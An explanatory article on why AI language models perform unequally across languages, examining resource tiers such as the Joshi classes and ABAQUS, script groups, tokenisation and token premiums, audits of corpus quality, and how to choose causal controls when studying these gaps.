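# Resource Tiers and Writing Systems as Explanations of Unequal AI Performance Across Languages

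## What resource tiers, script groups and tokenisers are

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work better in some languages than in others, and usually best in English. Researchers who measure the difference tend to explain it by saying that the languages in which models do worse are either "low-resource", meaning that little usable data exists in them, or written in a "non-Latin script".

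Both explanations appear in *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models. It takes five existing tests and adds professional translations where versions were missing, so that all five cover the same 12 Southeast Asian languages. One test has 250 school-level maths problems. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that anyone can download, solved 96.0% of them in English. It averaged 91.7% across the four languages that *DeepSEA* labels high-resource (Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino) and 83.6% across the eight it labels low-resource, which include Burmese, Khmer and Ilocano. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model, fell from 93.2% in English to 36.2% in the low-resource group, while Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash fell only from 99.2% to 96.4%. *DeepSEA* concludes that for models like Gemma, "data scarcity and script differences remain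 major hurdles".

Other tasks show wider gaps. In round-trip translation, a model translates a text into another language and then back. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that leading downloadable models score above 88 on a translation-quality scale for high-resource languages and below 50 for low-resource ones. A score below 50 means the output is unusable.

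### Resource tiers

A resource tier is a group of languages with roughly similar amounts of usable data. Most tiers in use today derive from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). *The State and Fate* sorted almost 2,500 languages by the number of labelled datasets and the number of Wikipedia pages in each language. In a labelled dataset, people have marked up text or speech with the answers a system should learn to give. The paper counted the labelled datasets listed in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association. It used Wikipedia pages as a proxy for unlabelled data, meaning plain text.

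Joshi and colleagues counted every dataset as one, whatever its size, because sizes are hard to compare across tasks. A translation system may need millions of examples where a question-answering system needs about a hundred thousand, and speech data is measured in hours. They illustrate the gap between languages by comparing Dutch, which had about 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogue entries, with Somali, which had 18 million speakers, 5,500 articles and 2 entries.

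They then plotted the languages by the two counts and drew boundaries around six clusters, the Joshi classes. The table gives their figures, except that the count for class 3 comes from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which restates the scheme. The Aya project later added the last column.

| Class | Joshi and colleagues' name | Languages | Speakers | Examples | Aya tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
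| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri | low |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | low |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish | low |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Cebuano, Hebrew | mid |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | high |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese | high |

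About 88% of the languages are in class 0. A language's class is hard to predict from its number of speakers. For example, Telugu has tens of millions of speakers but is in class 1.

The classes from 0 to 5 combine two counts, the amount of plain text and the number of labelled datasets. Class 4 languages have about as much plain text as class 5 languages but fewer labelled datasets. Class 3 languages also have a strong web presence but have too little labelled data to rank higher. Modern language models train mostly on plain text, so the difference between classes 4 and 5 may matter little for them, while the difference between classes 1 and 3 may matter a great deal.

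The familiar high, mid and low tiers come from merging the classes. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) did this for a model that follows instructions in 101 languages, from a project led by the research lab Cohere For AI. It put classes 4 and 5 in the higher tier, class 3 in the middle, and classes 0 to 2 in the lower. That gave 24 higher-resourced languages. The paper's table lists 24 mid-resourced and 53 lower-resourced languages, but its text gives 26 and 51.

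Üstün and colleagues treated the classes as a proxy for the data available to train language models, and called their grouping "inevitably imperfect". They used it to make scores in 101 languages easier to average and read, which is a more modest aim than explaining the scores.

A tier also does not directly describe any particular model. It reflects how much data existed for a language in certain catalogues and on Wikipedia around 2020, whereas a model's ability presumably depends on how much of the language its makers trained it on. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes modifying the classes with figures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a major source of training text. Researchers also assign the labels inconsistently. Joshi and colleagues put Indonesian and Cebuano in the same class, while Han and colleagues label Indonesian high-resource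 and Cebuano low-resource.

### Kinds of writing and script groups

Linguists class writing systems by what a single sign stands for. Comrie, in *Writing Systems*, describes five basic kinds:

- In an **alphabet**, a letter stands for one sound, consonant or vowel. English has an alphabet, though spellings like *rough* and *bough* stray from the principle.
- An **abjad** normally shows only the consonants. Omniglot's *Types of writing system*, an online guide, gives Arabic and Hebrew as examples. A reader can take the Hebrew letters for *p* and *h* as *po* ("here") or *pe* ("mouth").
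- An **abugida** has a basic sign for each consonant, and a mark attached to the sign gives the vowel. Thai works this way, and so does Devanagari, the script of Hindi.
- A **syllabary** has a separate sign for each syllable. Nothing in the Japanese hiragana signs for *hi* and *he* shows that both begin with the same consonant.
- In a **logographic** system, a sign stands for a unit of meaning. Mandarin has two words pronounced *hú*, "lake" and "pot", and Chinese writes them with two different characters.

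The same script can be a different type of writing system in different languages. Arabic script is an abjad when used for Arabic but an alphabet when used for Uyghur or Kurdish, because those languages' versions show every vowel. Japanese combines logographic characters with a syllabary, and Korean is now written almost entirely in an alphabet.

Studies of AI models mostly ignore these distinctions and use script groups, which are sets of languages treated as one category because they share, or supposedly share, a script. The crudest scheme separates Latin from all other scripts. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer one to test how well models judge other models' answers to questions about images. It sorts 25 languages into seven groups: Latin (13 languages), Cyrillic (3), Arabic (2), Devanagari (2), Greek (1), Hebrew (1) and "CJK", for Chinese, Japanese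 and Korean (3).

Some of the groups combine different writing systems, although their footnote describes each group as a distinct one. The Devanagari group consists of Hindi and Bengali, but Bengali has its own script. The CJK group contains a logographic system, a mixed one and an alphabet. Greek and Hebrew are each the only language in their group, so the effect of the script can't be separated from the effect of anything else about the language.

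### From text to tokens

The most concrete reason script matters to a language model is its tokeniser, which cuts text into units called tokens and replaces each with a number. The model takes in and produces sequences of these numbers, not letters.

Tokenisers start from text as computers store it. UTF-8, the standard used on almost the whole internet, stores each character as one to four bytes. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) bases the number of bytes on the number assigned to each character. Characters 0 to 127, which include the unaccented Latin letters, take one byte. Characters 128 to 2,047, which include the basic Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters, take two. Characters 2,048 to 65,535, which include Devanagari, Thai and nearly all everyday Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, take three.

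In UTF-8, the letter *n* takes one byte (6E in hexadecimal), while the Devanagari letter for the same sound, न, takes three (E0 A4 A8). The English word "name" takes four bytes. Its Hindi equivalent, नाम, takes nine because its two consonants and vowel mark are separate characters of three bytes each. Some Latin letters also take three bytes, such as the Vietnamese ế.

A model that read raw bytes would face very long sequences, so tokenisers join common neighbours into larger pieces. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which began in the 1990s as a way to compress files. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, show it at work on a toy text, "she_shakes_shoes", where the underscore stands for a space:

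1. Start with single characters as the vocabulary. The text is 16 tokens long.
2. Find the most frequent pair of neighbours. It is *s* and *h*, which occur together three times. Join them everywhere and add *sh* to the vocabulary.
3. Count again. The underscore and *sh* now stand together twice, so *_sh* becomes a token.
4. Count again. *e* and *s* stand together twice, so *es* becomes a token.
5. Every remaining pair occurs only once, so stop. The text is now nine tokens long: sh, e, _sh, a, k, es, _sh, o, es.

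Real tokenisers learn their merges from a large collection of text and stop when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. That size ranged from about 32,000 to 200,000 tokens in the ten tokenisers that Churchill and Skiena compared. Developers train the tokeniser before the model, and the merges normally stay fixed afterwards.

Many tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters. Such a tokeniser can always fall back on single bytes, so, as *Inherited Weights* (2026) points out, it never needs an "unknown" token, the placeholder that other tokenisers use for text outside their vocabulary. The placeholder can make a tokeniser look much more efficient than it is, because one unknown token may stand for a long stretch of text. This is probably why Churchill and Skiena found Google's T5 tokeniser using far fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. They suggest that its vocabulary includes many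 Chinese characters, but most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, and by their own count the vocabulary contains only ten three-byte characters.

When merging starts from bytes, the Hindi letter न needs two merges to become a single token, and only then can the procedure build syllables and words. In English, the first merge already produces a two-letter piece. Whether the tokeniser learns the merges for Hindi depends on how often Hindi occurs in its training text, which Churchill and Skiena note is usually dominated by English and other data-rich languages. The two popular explanations are therefore hard to separate, because the script fixes how many bytes a text has and the supply of data largely determines how many of those bytes the tokeniser merges.

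### Fertility and token premium

Two measures describe the outcome. **Fertility** is the average number of tokens per word. The **token premium** compares a text with its English translation: it is the number of tokens the text needs in the one language divided by the number it needs in English. In symbols, for a language ℓ,

premium(ℓ) = N(ℓ) / N(English)

where N is the count of tokens that a given tokeniser produces for the same content. A premium of 2 means twice as many tokens. Where a company charges by the token, that doubles the price, and it halves the amount of text that fits into the model's limited working space.

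OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), for example, demonstrates a new tokeniser with one greeting in 20 languages, giving token counts before and after the change. The English version, which begins "Hello, my name is GPT-4o", and the Hindi version each have 17 words. The byte counts below follow from the UTF-8 rule.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 17 | 17 |
| Bytes | 82 | 219 |
| Tokens, older tokeniser | 27 | 90 |
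| Fertility, older tokeniser | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Token premium, older tokeniser | 1 | 3.3 |
| Tokens, newer tokeniser | 24 | 31 |
| Fertility, newer tokeniser | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Token premium, newer tokeniser | 1 | 1.3 |

The older tokeniser averaged 2.4 bytes per token on the Hindi sentence, which is less than one Devanagari character, and the newer one averages about seven. The premium dropped from 3.3 to 1.3 for the same sentence in the same script, so a high premium depends on both the language and the tokeniser and is not a fixed property of Devanagari. Han and colleagues found the same with Lao, whose premium (they call it "relative token fertility") was nearly 7 with GPT-5's tokeniser and 2.3 with Gemini-3-Pro's.

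Fertility can also suggest a larger gap between languages than the premium does. OpenAI's Turkish greeting has only 13 words, because Turkish uses endings where English uses separate words. The older tokeniser split it into 39 tokens, which gives a fertility of 3.0, almost double the English figure, but a premium of only 1.4. Fertility is also harder to calculate for Chinese and Japanese, which put no spaces between words, because someone must first decide what counts as a word. The premium is therefore the safer measure for comparing languages.

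Even the premium is calculated in two ways. Churchill and Skiena calculate a ratio for each sentence and average the ratios. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), a study of French and the regional languages of France, divides one language's total tokens by another's, as *Inherited Weights* does. The results can differ because averaging ratios gives a short sentence as much weight as a long one.

The extra cost follows from a high premium by arithmetic, but the claim that a high premium also makes a model less accurate, for example at maths, needs separate evidence.

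### Closed and open models

People can use a closed model, such as GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, only through its owner's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, such as Gemma, Qwen or Meta's Llama. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The closed-open gap is a closed model's score minus an open model's score on the same test in the same language. On the maths problems of Han and colleagues, Gemini-3.7-Flash beats Gemma-3-27B by 3.2 points in English and by 12.8 in the low-resource tier. Google makes both, so a closed-open gap can compare two models from the same company.

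A model can be called "open" even if outsiders do not know what went into its training. Üstün and colleagues disclosed an unusual amount about Aya, including the languages and the mixture of datasets they used to teach it to follow instructions, and the share of English (21.5%). Many open models come with weights and a tokeniser but no breakdown of training text by language, and the makers of closed models do not generally publish one either. Some reports also leave out multilingual results. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) note in *OmnilingualGAIA2* that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, which describes the model's testing, reports no multilingual performance.

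Tokenisers are easier to inspect than training data. *The Invisible Language Tax* checked its token counts against official releases from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, and OpenAI's best-known models are closed. A researcher can therefore measure the token premium of some closed models exactly without knowing how much Hindi or Lao they were trained on. Researchers use resource tiers as a substitute for those training data figures, which only the companies have.

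### Explaining a gap or labelling it

If a model does badly in a language because the language is low-resource, or because of its script, then changing the amount of training text or the script should change the score. For example, training on more Ilocano text should raise the Ilocano score, and Hindi should score differently in Latin letters than in Devanagari. If such changes had no effect, the tier or script group would still show which languages score low, but would not explain why.

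The Southeast Asian results cannot show whether resource tier or script better explains unequal performance. Gemma-3-27B solved only 68.8% of the maths problems in Ilocano, which uses the Latin alphabet, so script alone does not explain the gaps. Thai, which is written in an abugida, is the only high-tier language that does not use the Latin alphabet, so any comparison of scripts within that tier is between Thai and three other languages.

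Some causes of unequal performance fit neither resource tiers nor script groups. Caciolai and colleagues, at Meta, had seven AI agents carry out tasks such as handling email and calendars in English and ten other languages. They attributed about 35% of the gap between English and the other languages to errors in translating the test. Native-speaker linguists who reviewed the agents' work traced the most consequential cases of overreach to the lack of articles and plural markings in Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian. No script group contains just those three languages, and resource tiers don't take grammar into account.

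Gemini-3.7-Flash was tested on the same 12 languages, with the same tiers and scripts, and lost less than three points, while Gemma lost more than twelve. Any effect of tier and script on scores therefore varies between models, and it remains unclear whether these groupings explain the gaps or only label them.

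## What audits of the resource labels found

A resource tier can explain scores only if the languages in it share something that affects a model's performance. Several groups of researchers have checked whether they do, some by reading the papers that use the labels and others by examining the counts the labels are based on.

### What "low-resource" refers to

Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, used a Gemini model to help review the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. They found 4,789 papers that call a language "low-resource" or something similar. Together these papers apply the label to 1,073 languages, which range from a few hundred speakers to over a billion.

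The field never agreed on a definition of "low-resourced", as Hämäläinen (2021) complained in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*. Hämäläinen lists papers that use the term for Chinese, Arabic, Japanese, Dutch and Finnish. Finnish has only about five million speakers, but it has plenty of novels, films and television, and people can study in it from preschool to a doctorate. Researchers who lack Finnish data could collect some. Endangered languages have different problems. Skolt Sami, with about 300 native speakers, has an extensive digital dictionary, but two texts can encode the same word with different characters that look identical on screen. A computer then treats them as two words, and more text would not fix that.

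In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) studied how research papers use the term "low-resource". They searched titles and abstracts from leading language and speech conferences for "low-resource" and "under-resource" and found 868 papers. Only about 65% of these used the term for languages. About 27% used it for a task or subject area with little labelled data, and 12% used it for a shortage that the researchers had created themselves by leaving data out. Some papers used it in more than one of these ways. From the papers on real low-resource languages, Nigatu and colleagues randomly selected 150 published between 2017 and 2023. They read each one and noted how it defined the term, which languages it studied and what difficulties it mentioned.

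The definitions drew on four aspects of a language's situation:

- socio-political conditions, such as poverty or exclusion from schools and government
- human and digital resources, meaning native speakers, linguists, researchers and access to devices
- artifacts, meaning grammars, datasets and software
- agency, or how much say a community has in what others build for its language

These aspects affect one another. Until 1948, for example, US federal policy forced Indigenous children to assimilate, and schools punished them for speaking their languages. This is partly why Cherokee has few speakers today, and few speakers produce little text. Even the papers that defined the term by data used different criteria. The most common was a lack of labelled data (39.8%). A lack of online data, which matters more to today's language models, accounted for 6.9%.

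Languages with similar amounts of data can differ widely in other resources. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, for example, are both in Joshi class 1. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, but has a good range of software. Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000 speakers and schools that teach in it, but less software. Nigatu and colleagues conclude that researchers should say which resource a language is short of.

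In *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks*, Keet and Khumalo (2023) prefer "low-resourced" to "low-resource". They argue that the shorter form suggests a permanent property, whereas "low-resourced" describes a state that a language can leave, as Arabic has. They reserve "under-resourced" for a language that lacks what a particular task needs.

*Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) distinguishes "data-constrained" settings from truly low-resource languages. In a data-constrained setting, researchers train a model on a small part of the web text available in a high-resource language. That sample still covers a wide range of topics, whereas text in a truly low-resource language often comes from a few sources, such as scripture, government documents or Wikipedia. Experiments on such samples may therefore understate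 how hard it is to train a model on a low-resource language.

### A continuous score for 8,168 languages

Massoud and Ahmadi propose replacing the tiers with ABAQUS, a score from 0 to 100. They calculated it for 8,168 languages from six kinds of resource.

| Dimension | What they count | Maximum (M) | Weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Multilingual models that list the language | 11 | 6 |
| Corpora | Large text collections that include it | 9 | 5 |
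| Benchmarks | Multilingual tests that include it | 9 | 5 |
| Parallel data | Sentences with translations | see below | 4 |
| Grammars | Published grammars | 30 | 2 |
| Dictionaries | Published dictionaries | 20 | 2 |

They first turn each count c into a number n between 0 and 1:

n = ln(1 + c) / ln(1 + M), with anything above 1 cut to 1

Parallel data has a formula of its own. It combines the number of translation collections that include the language (20%), the number of languages it has translations with (40%) and the number of sentences (40%), all on logarithmic scales. The final score S is the weighted average of the six values of n:

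S = 100 × Σ(w × n) / Σw

The weights add up to 24, so models make up a quarter of the score and grammars a twelfth. Because of the logarithm, the first few items count most, so a language's first corpus adds 6.3 points while its ninth adds about one. A language that appears in one corpus and in one model's list gets 13 points, regardless of how little text the two listings represent.

Most languages score very low. ABAQUS gives 6,012 of them (73.6%) a score below 10, including 3,609 that score zero. Only 210 languages appear in any of the nine benchmarks.

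The index and the Joshi classes have 1,882 languages in common. The median score rises from 7.7 in class 0 to 95.7 in class 5, and the classes account for 61% of the variance in scores. The rest is variation within classes. Class 0 is the most mixed, with scores from 0 to 60. Of its languages, 12.0% have none of the six resources, 40.7% have only a grammar or dictionary, and 47.3% have at least one digital resource. Comparing two class 0 languages therefore does not hold their resources equal, which leaves residual confounding.

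### Whether the score predicts performance

Massoud and Ahmadi also tested whether AI systems perform better in languages with more resources. For translation, three systems translated Bible verses into and out of English. For sentence matching, seven models searched for a verse's translation among many other verses. For inference, three models judged whether one sentence follows from another, using material also drawn from the Bible. For reading comprehension, they used published scores on Belebele, a multiple-choice test.

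The table gives rank correlations. A value of 1 means that ranking the languages by the resource and by the results gives the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| | Translation | Sentence matching | Inference | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages tested | 807 | 807 | 833 | 112 |
| Corpora | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Models | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
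| Benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Parallel data | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Grammars | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| Dictionaries | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.22 |
| Composite, weights fitted to the task | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Number of speakers | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

A fifth task, labelling words by part of speech in 71 languages, was inconclusive because nearly all the scores were close to the maximum.

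The composite never beats the best single dimension, even with weights fitted to the task. Massoud and Ahmadi accept this and recommend the composite only for surveying the world's languages, not for predicting results. In their own figures, the number of speakers predicts translation and sentence matching better than the composite does, which contradicts their claim that the composite consistently beats simple measures such as speaker numbers.

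A resource can predict performance well without causing it. Benchmark coverage is the best predictor on two tasks and nearly the best on the other two, even though including a language in a test doesn't teach a model anything. The most likely reason is that researchers write tests for languages that already have plenty of text, translations and attention.

Some of the dimensions also measure almost the same thing. Corpus coverage and model coverage correlate at 0.91 because developers train their models on these corpora or similar ones. The correlation between corpus coverage and translation performance is partly circular, because one of the corpora, MADLAD-400, supplied the training data for one of the three translation systems. Without MADLAD-400, that correlation falls from 0.49 to 0.33.

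The main limitation of ABAQUS is that it gives a language full credit for appearing in a corpus, whether the corpus contains a billion good sentences in that language or a thousand bad ones. It also depends heavily on individual sources. Meta's Omnilingual MT, a translation system for some 1,600 languages, is the only model listed for 499 languages, 452 of which have no other digital resource. Massoud and Ahmadi could also test only languages that have test data. Correlations are strongest for reading comprehension, but the 112 languages tested are mostly better-resourced ones.

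### One language in several tiers

Other measures of resources often give a language a different tier from the one it has in the Joshi or Aya schemes.

One alternative is a language's share of the web archive Common Crawl. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) used the shares in an early 2025 crawl. It labelled English (43.37%), Spanish (4.64%) and French (4.52%) high-resource, Arabic (0.66%) and Hindi (0.20%) medium-resource, and Yoruba (0.0009%) extremely low-resource. The paper's table gives no numerical thresholds, so the line between high and medium could fall anywhere between 0.66% and 4.52%. English and Spanish are in the same tier, although English's share is more than nine times as large.

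*Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?* (2026) classifies languages by the size of their Wikipedia and the number of entries they have in databases of facts such as Wikidata. A language is low-resource if it falls in the bottom quarter on both measures, high-resource if it falls in the top quarter on both, and medium-resource if it falls in the middle half on both. Most languages come out as medium-resource, and some fit no category because they fall in different ranges on the two measures. The Joshi scheme instead puts most languages in its lowest class. Much of the difference comes from the method, since cutting at quartiles always puts half the languages in the middle on each measure.

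Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, divided each language's number of catalogued datasets by its number of speakers. They used the Linguistic Data Consortium's catalogue and the LRE Map, a register set up under the European Language Resources Association, so their sources are much the same as those behind the Joshi classes. Of the 200 most widely spoken languages, 118 had no dataset in either catalogue, and another 23 had fewer than one dataset per ten million speakers.

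They then checked whether those 141 languages really lacked data. For each one they collected up to 400 research papers, had a language model pick out references to datasets, and verified the results by hand. They found 609 datasets in 53 of the languages. Nepali had 30 and Setswana 26, although neither language appears in the catalogues, and Assamese had 31 against one catalogue entry. A low count in a catalogue can therefore mean that nobody registered the data. But only 356 of the 609 datasets had a working public link, so a dataset mentioned in a paper may not be available. *Is Spoken Hungarian Low-resource?* (2026) reports similar problems with speech data. The catalogues give no overview of how many hours or speakers the recordings cover, and links often stop working.

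Keet and Khumalo sort languages into five levels using their own expert judgement instead of dataset counts. They list 11 features, including funding, teachers, government policy and the choice of software. English is alone at the top. Dutch and German are in the second level, and Arabic as used in Africa is in the third, with Italian. The Joshi classes instead rank Arabic (class 5) above Dutch (class 4).

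The table shows six languages whose tier depends on the measure. The low-resource label for Basque comes from the title of a study by Sainz and colleagues (2025).

| Language | Joshi class | Aya tier | Other placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 5 | high | Medium by Common Crawl share; third of five levels by expert judgement |
| Hindi | 4 | high | Medium by Common Crawl share |
| Italian | 4 | high | Third of five levels by expert judgement |
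| Basque | 4 | high | "Low-resource" according to Sainz and colleagues |
| Indonesian | 3 | mid | High in *DeepSEA*; 11th of 8,168 in ABAQUS; almost absent from catalogues for its number of speakers |
| Cebuano | 3 | mid | Low in *DeepSEA*; almost absent from catalogues for its number of speakers |

Basque is in the same class as Russian despite having far fewer speakers. Massoud and Ahmadi also find that Basque and Welsh score unusually well for their size, and credit the work of institutions and volunteers. Such work may produce good datasets and software without producing nearly as much text as exists in Russian.

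Cebuano, a language of the Philippines with about 21 million speakers, is harder to justify in class 3. Tan and Duan found three catalogue entries for it and one dataset in research papers. With so few labelled datasets, it can only have reached class 3 through its Wikipedia pages. A bot wrote an enormous number of those pages by filling in templates, so the class probably reflects the bot's output more than Cebuano writing by people.

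Massoud and Ahmadi give Malay about 250 million speakers but a score of only 24, while the closely related Indonesian ranks 11th in the world. They explain that researchers file most data from this group of closely related varieties under the code for Indonesian. Speakers are also hard to divide between the two languages. Tan and Duan count 252 million speakers of Indonesian, probably largely the same people Massoud and Ahmadi count as Malay speakers. A model trained on a lot of Indonesian has in effect been trained on a lot of Malay, regardless of Malay's tier.

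### What the counted text contains

The measures above mostly assume that text labelled as a certain language is in that language and of decent quality. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2022) tested this assumption by examining 100 random samples from each of 205 language-specific corpora in five large public datasets. It found that the corpora of lower-resource languages in particular were full of text in the wrong language, poor sentences and material that wasn't language at all.

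Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) found that the problem persists. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, they applied the same method to Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and Switzerland. A native speaker checked 100 examples from each collection.

| Collection | Stated size | Usable share of the sample | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (Lombard–English) | 8,725,803 | 1% | Noise |
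| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | Other languages, such as Romansh and Piedmontese |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | Boilerplate and other languages, including Romanian car advertisements |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | Bot-written Wikipedia stubs |
| OLDI Seed (Lombard–English) | 6,193 | 99% | Almost none |

The only large set of reliable quality in the table has about 6,000 Lombard sentences with English translations, although Lombard has millions if judged by stated size alone. Even in the good text, most sentences follow western Lombard spelling, and the eastern varieties barely appear.

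Results for some other languages are better. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers check documents in 23 languages. They found few in the wrong language, except that the Bosnian collection was mostly Serbian and the Asturian one often contained Spanish. They checked between 50 and 1,000 documents per language, depending on the annotators available. If errors are concentrated in small languages, as these audits suggest, raw counts overstate the resources of the lowest tier most, and the real gap between the tiers is wider than it looks.

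Many of the errors come from language identification software, which decides what language a web page is in. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of Slovak web text, notes that the major multilingual collections all depend on this software and are exposed to its mistakes. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these programs on web text that more than eighty volunteers had labelled line by line, covering 109 languages and varieties. None of the programs did well on every kind of text, and earlier tests had overestimated their accuracy on web pages for many languages. For many small languages, the programs are trained mainly on religious texts. One program, GlotLID, tends to pick out religious passages from the web, so the text it collects is both scarce and narrow in range.

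Volunteers who labelled the same line also disagreed in 3.2% of cases, and more than half of those disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic. Some lines had both a Malay and an Indonesian label, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues kept both because they could not choose. The amount of text available in such languages therefore cannot be counted exactly.

The Joshi classes are also getting old. A study that applies the original 2020 classes to a 2026 model relies on counts about six years old. FineWeb2, a web collection from 2025, covers 1,871 languages, and the Apertus models of the same year cover 1,849. This broad coverage is one reason nearly half the class 0 languages now have at least one digital resource in ABAQUS, although for some of them that resource may be a single model's claim to support the language.

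### The case for keeping tiers

Tiers give researchers a shared vocabulary, and the Joshi classes cover almost 2,500 languages with a published rule. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) found that most of the studies it reviewed divide languages only into high- and low-resource, using criteria that vary a lot. It credits only Joshi and colleagues with a quantitative approach. Even Nigatu and colleagues, who object to the loose use of "low-resource", recommend Joshi's six classes as a precise way to describe how much data a language has. A rough grouping was good enough for Üstün and colleagues, who needed tiers only to summarise Aya's results.

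Broad bands can also be more reliable than exact scores. When Massoud and Ahmadi gave all six dimensions equal weight, the new order of the languages that had scored between 10 and 20 correlated only weakly with the original order (rank correlation 0.22), but 79% of them stayed in that band. When they varied each weight at random by up to half, 96.7% of the languages that had scored above zero but below 10 stayed below 10. Much of the extra precision that a ranking of 8,168 languages seems to offer over a set of tiers depends on the choice of weights.

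ABAQUS also confirms the order of the Joshi classes. In 96.2% of pairs of languages from different classes, the language in the higher class has the higher score. This is good evidence that the classes measure something real, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. Class 0 is so large that, with the original class sizes, about 97% of these pairs include a class 0 language, and nearly three-quarters compare class 0 with class 1. Only about one pair in a thousand compares a class 3 language with one from class 4 or 5, the boundary between Aya's middle and higher tiers, so the 96.2% figure would hardly change even if the classes ordered all of those pairs wrongly.

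## When a variable can serve as a control

To test whether script affects a model's scores, researchers usually compare languages within one resource tier, or put tier and script into the same regression. A regression is a formula fitted to data that estimates how much an outcome changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. Either way, the researchers say they have controlled for resources, but *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that authors may write "We controlled for" a variable when they did not. A control works only if it has the right place in the chain of causes and the researchers have measured it well.

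### What causes what

The main causal paths are:

- history, wealth and number of speakers → amount of text online
- amount of text → what the model learns → score
- amount of text → tokenisation → score
- script → tokenisation → score
- script → borrowing from related languages → score
- history → script

*Measuring Linguistic Diversity During COVID-19* (2021) supports the first step in the chain. It compared how much text different countries produce online and found that, with a few exceptions, output closely follows population, internet access and GDP. More text then helps because the model trains on more of the language and the tokeniser learns more merges for it.

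Script also affects performance in two ways, through tokenisation and through how much a model can learn from text in related languages. *The Script Tax* (Dixit and Dixit, 2026) compared the same content in two spellings and found that one needed about three times as many tokens per word. Marathi and Gujarati are both related to Hindi, but Marathi shares Hindi's Devanagari script, while Gujarati has its own. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that models with up to 9 billion weights represent different scripts largely separately, which probably makes it harder for them to use Hindi text to learn Gujarati.

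The last path links a language's script to its speakers' wealth and to how much they write online, because the same history shaped all three. Missionaries wrote Yoruba in Latin letters, and Soviet policy gave Kazakh a Cyrillic alphabet.

A **confounder** is a common cause of two things, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. The amount of text in a language is a confounder of tokenisation and scores. Having little text leads to both poor tokenisation and a poorly trained model, so poor tokenisation would accompany low scores even if it did no harm. A **mediator** is a step through which a cause has its effect, as tokenisation is between script and scores.

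Confounders and mediators are easy to mix up. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) linked higher fertility to lower accuracy in African languages and acknowledged that they had not separated fertility from the supply of training data. They also wrote that training data "mediated" part of the link. But the text exists before anyone trains a tokeniser on it, so it is a confounder, not a mediator.

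### Total and direct effects

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain that estimating the effect of one variable on another requires blocking every non-causal path between them and leaving the causal paths open. A control is good if it blocks non-causal paths, and bad if it blocks part of the effect or opens a new non-causal path.

The **total effect** of script is the whole difference it would make to write Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, including the difference due to changed tokenisation. Holding the token premium fixed removes that part of the effect, a mistake known as overcontrol. The **direct effect** is what remains when tokenisation stays the same, which on the paths above is mainly borrowing.

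Both are reasonable things to want to know. Someone deciding whether to convert Hindi into Latin letters before training a model on it needs the total effect. A company that wants to know whether a better tokeniser would close the gap needs the direct effect as well, because that is the part a better tokeniser would leave. The controls differ accordingly:

| Effect on scores | Hold fixed | Leave free |
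|---|---|---|
| Script, total | Amount of text | Tokenisation, borrowing |
| Script, with tokenisation fixed | Amount of text, tokenisation | Borrowing |
| Tokenisation | Amount of text, script | |
| Amount of text, total | Script, and wealth and history where they affect scores in other ways | Tokenisation |

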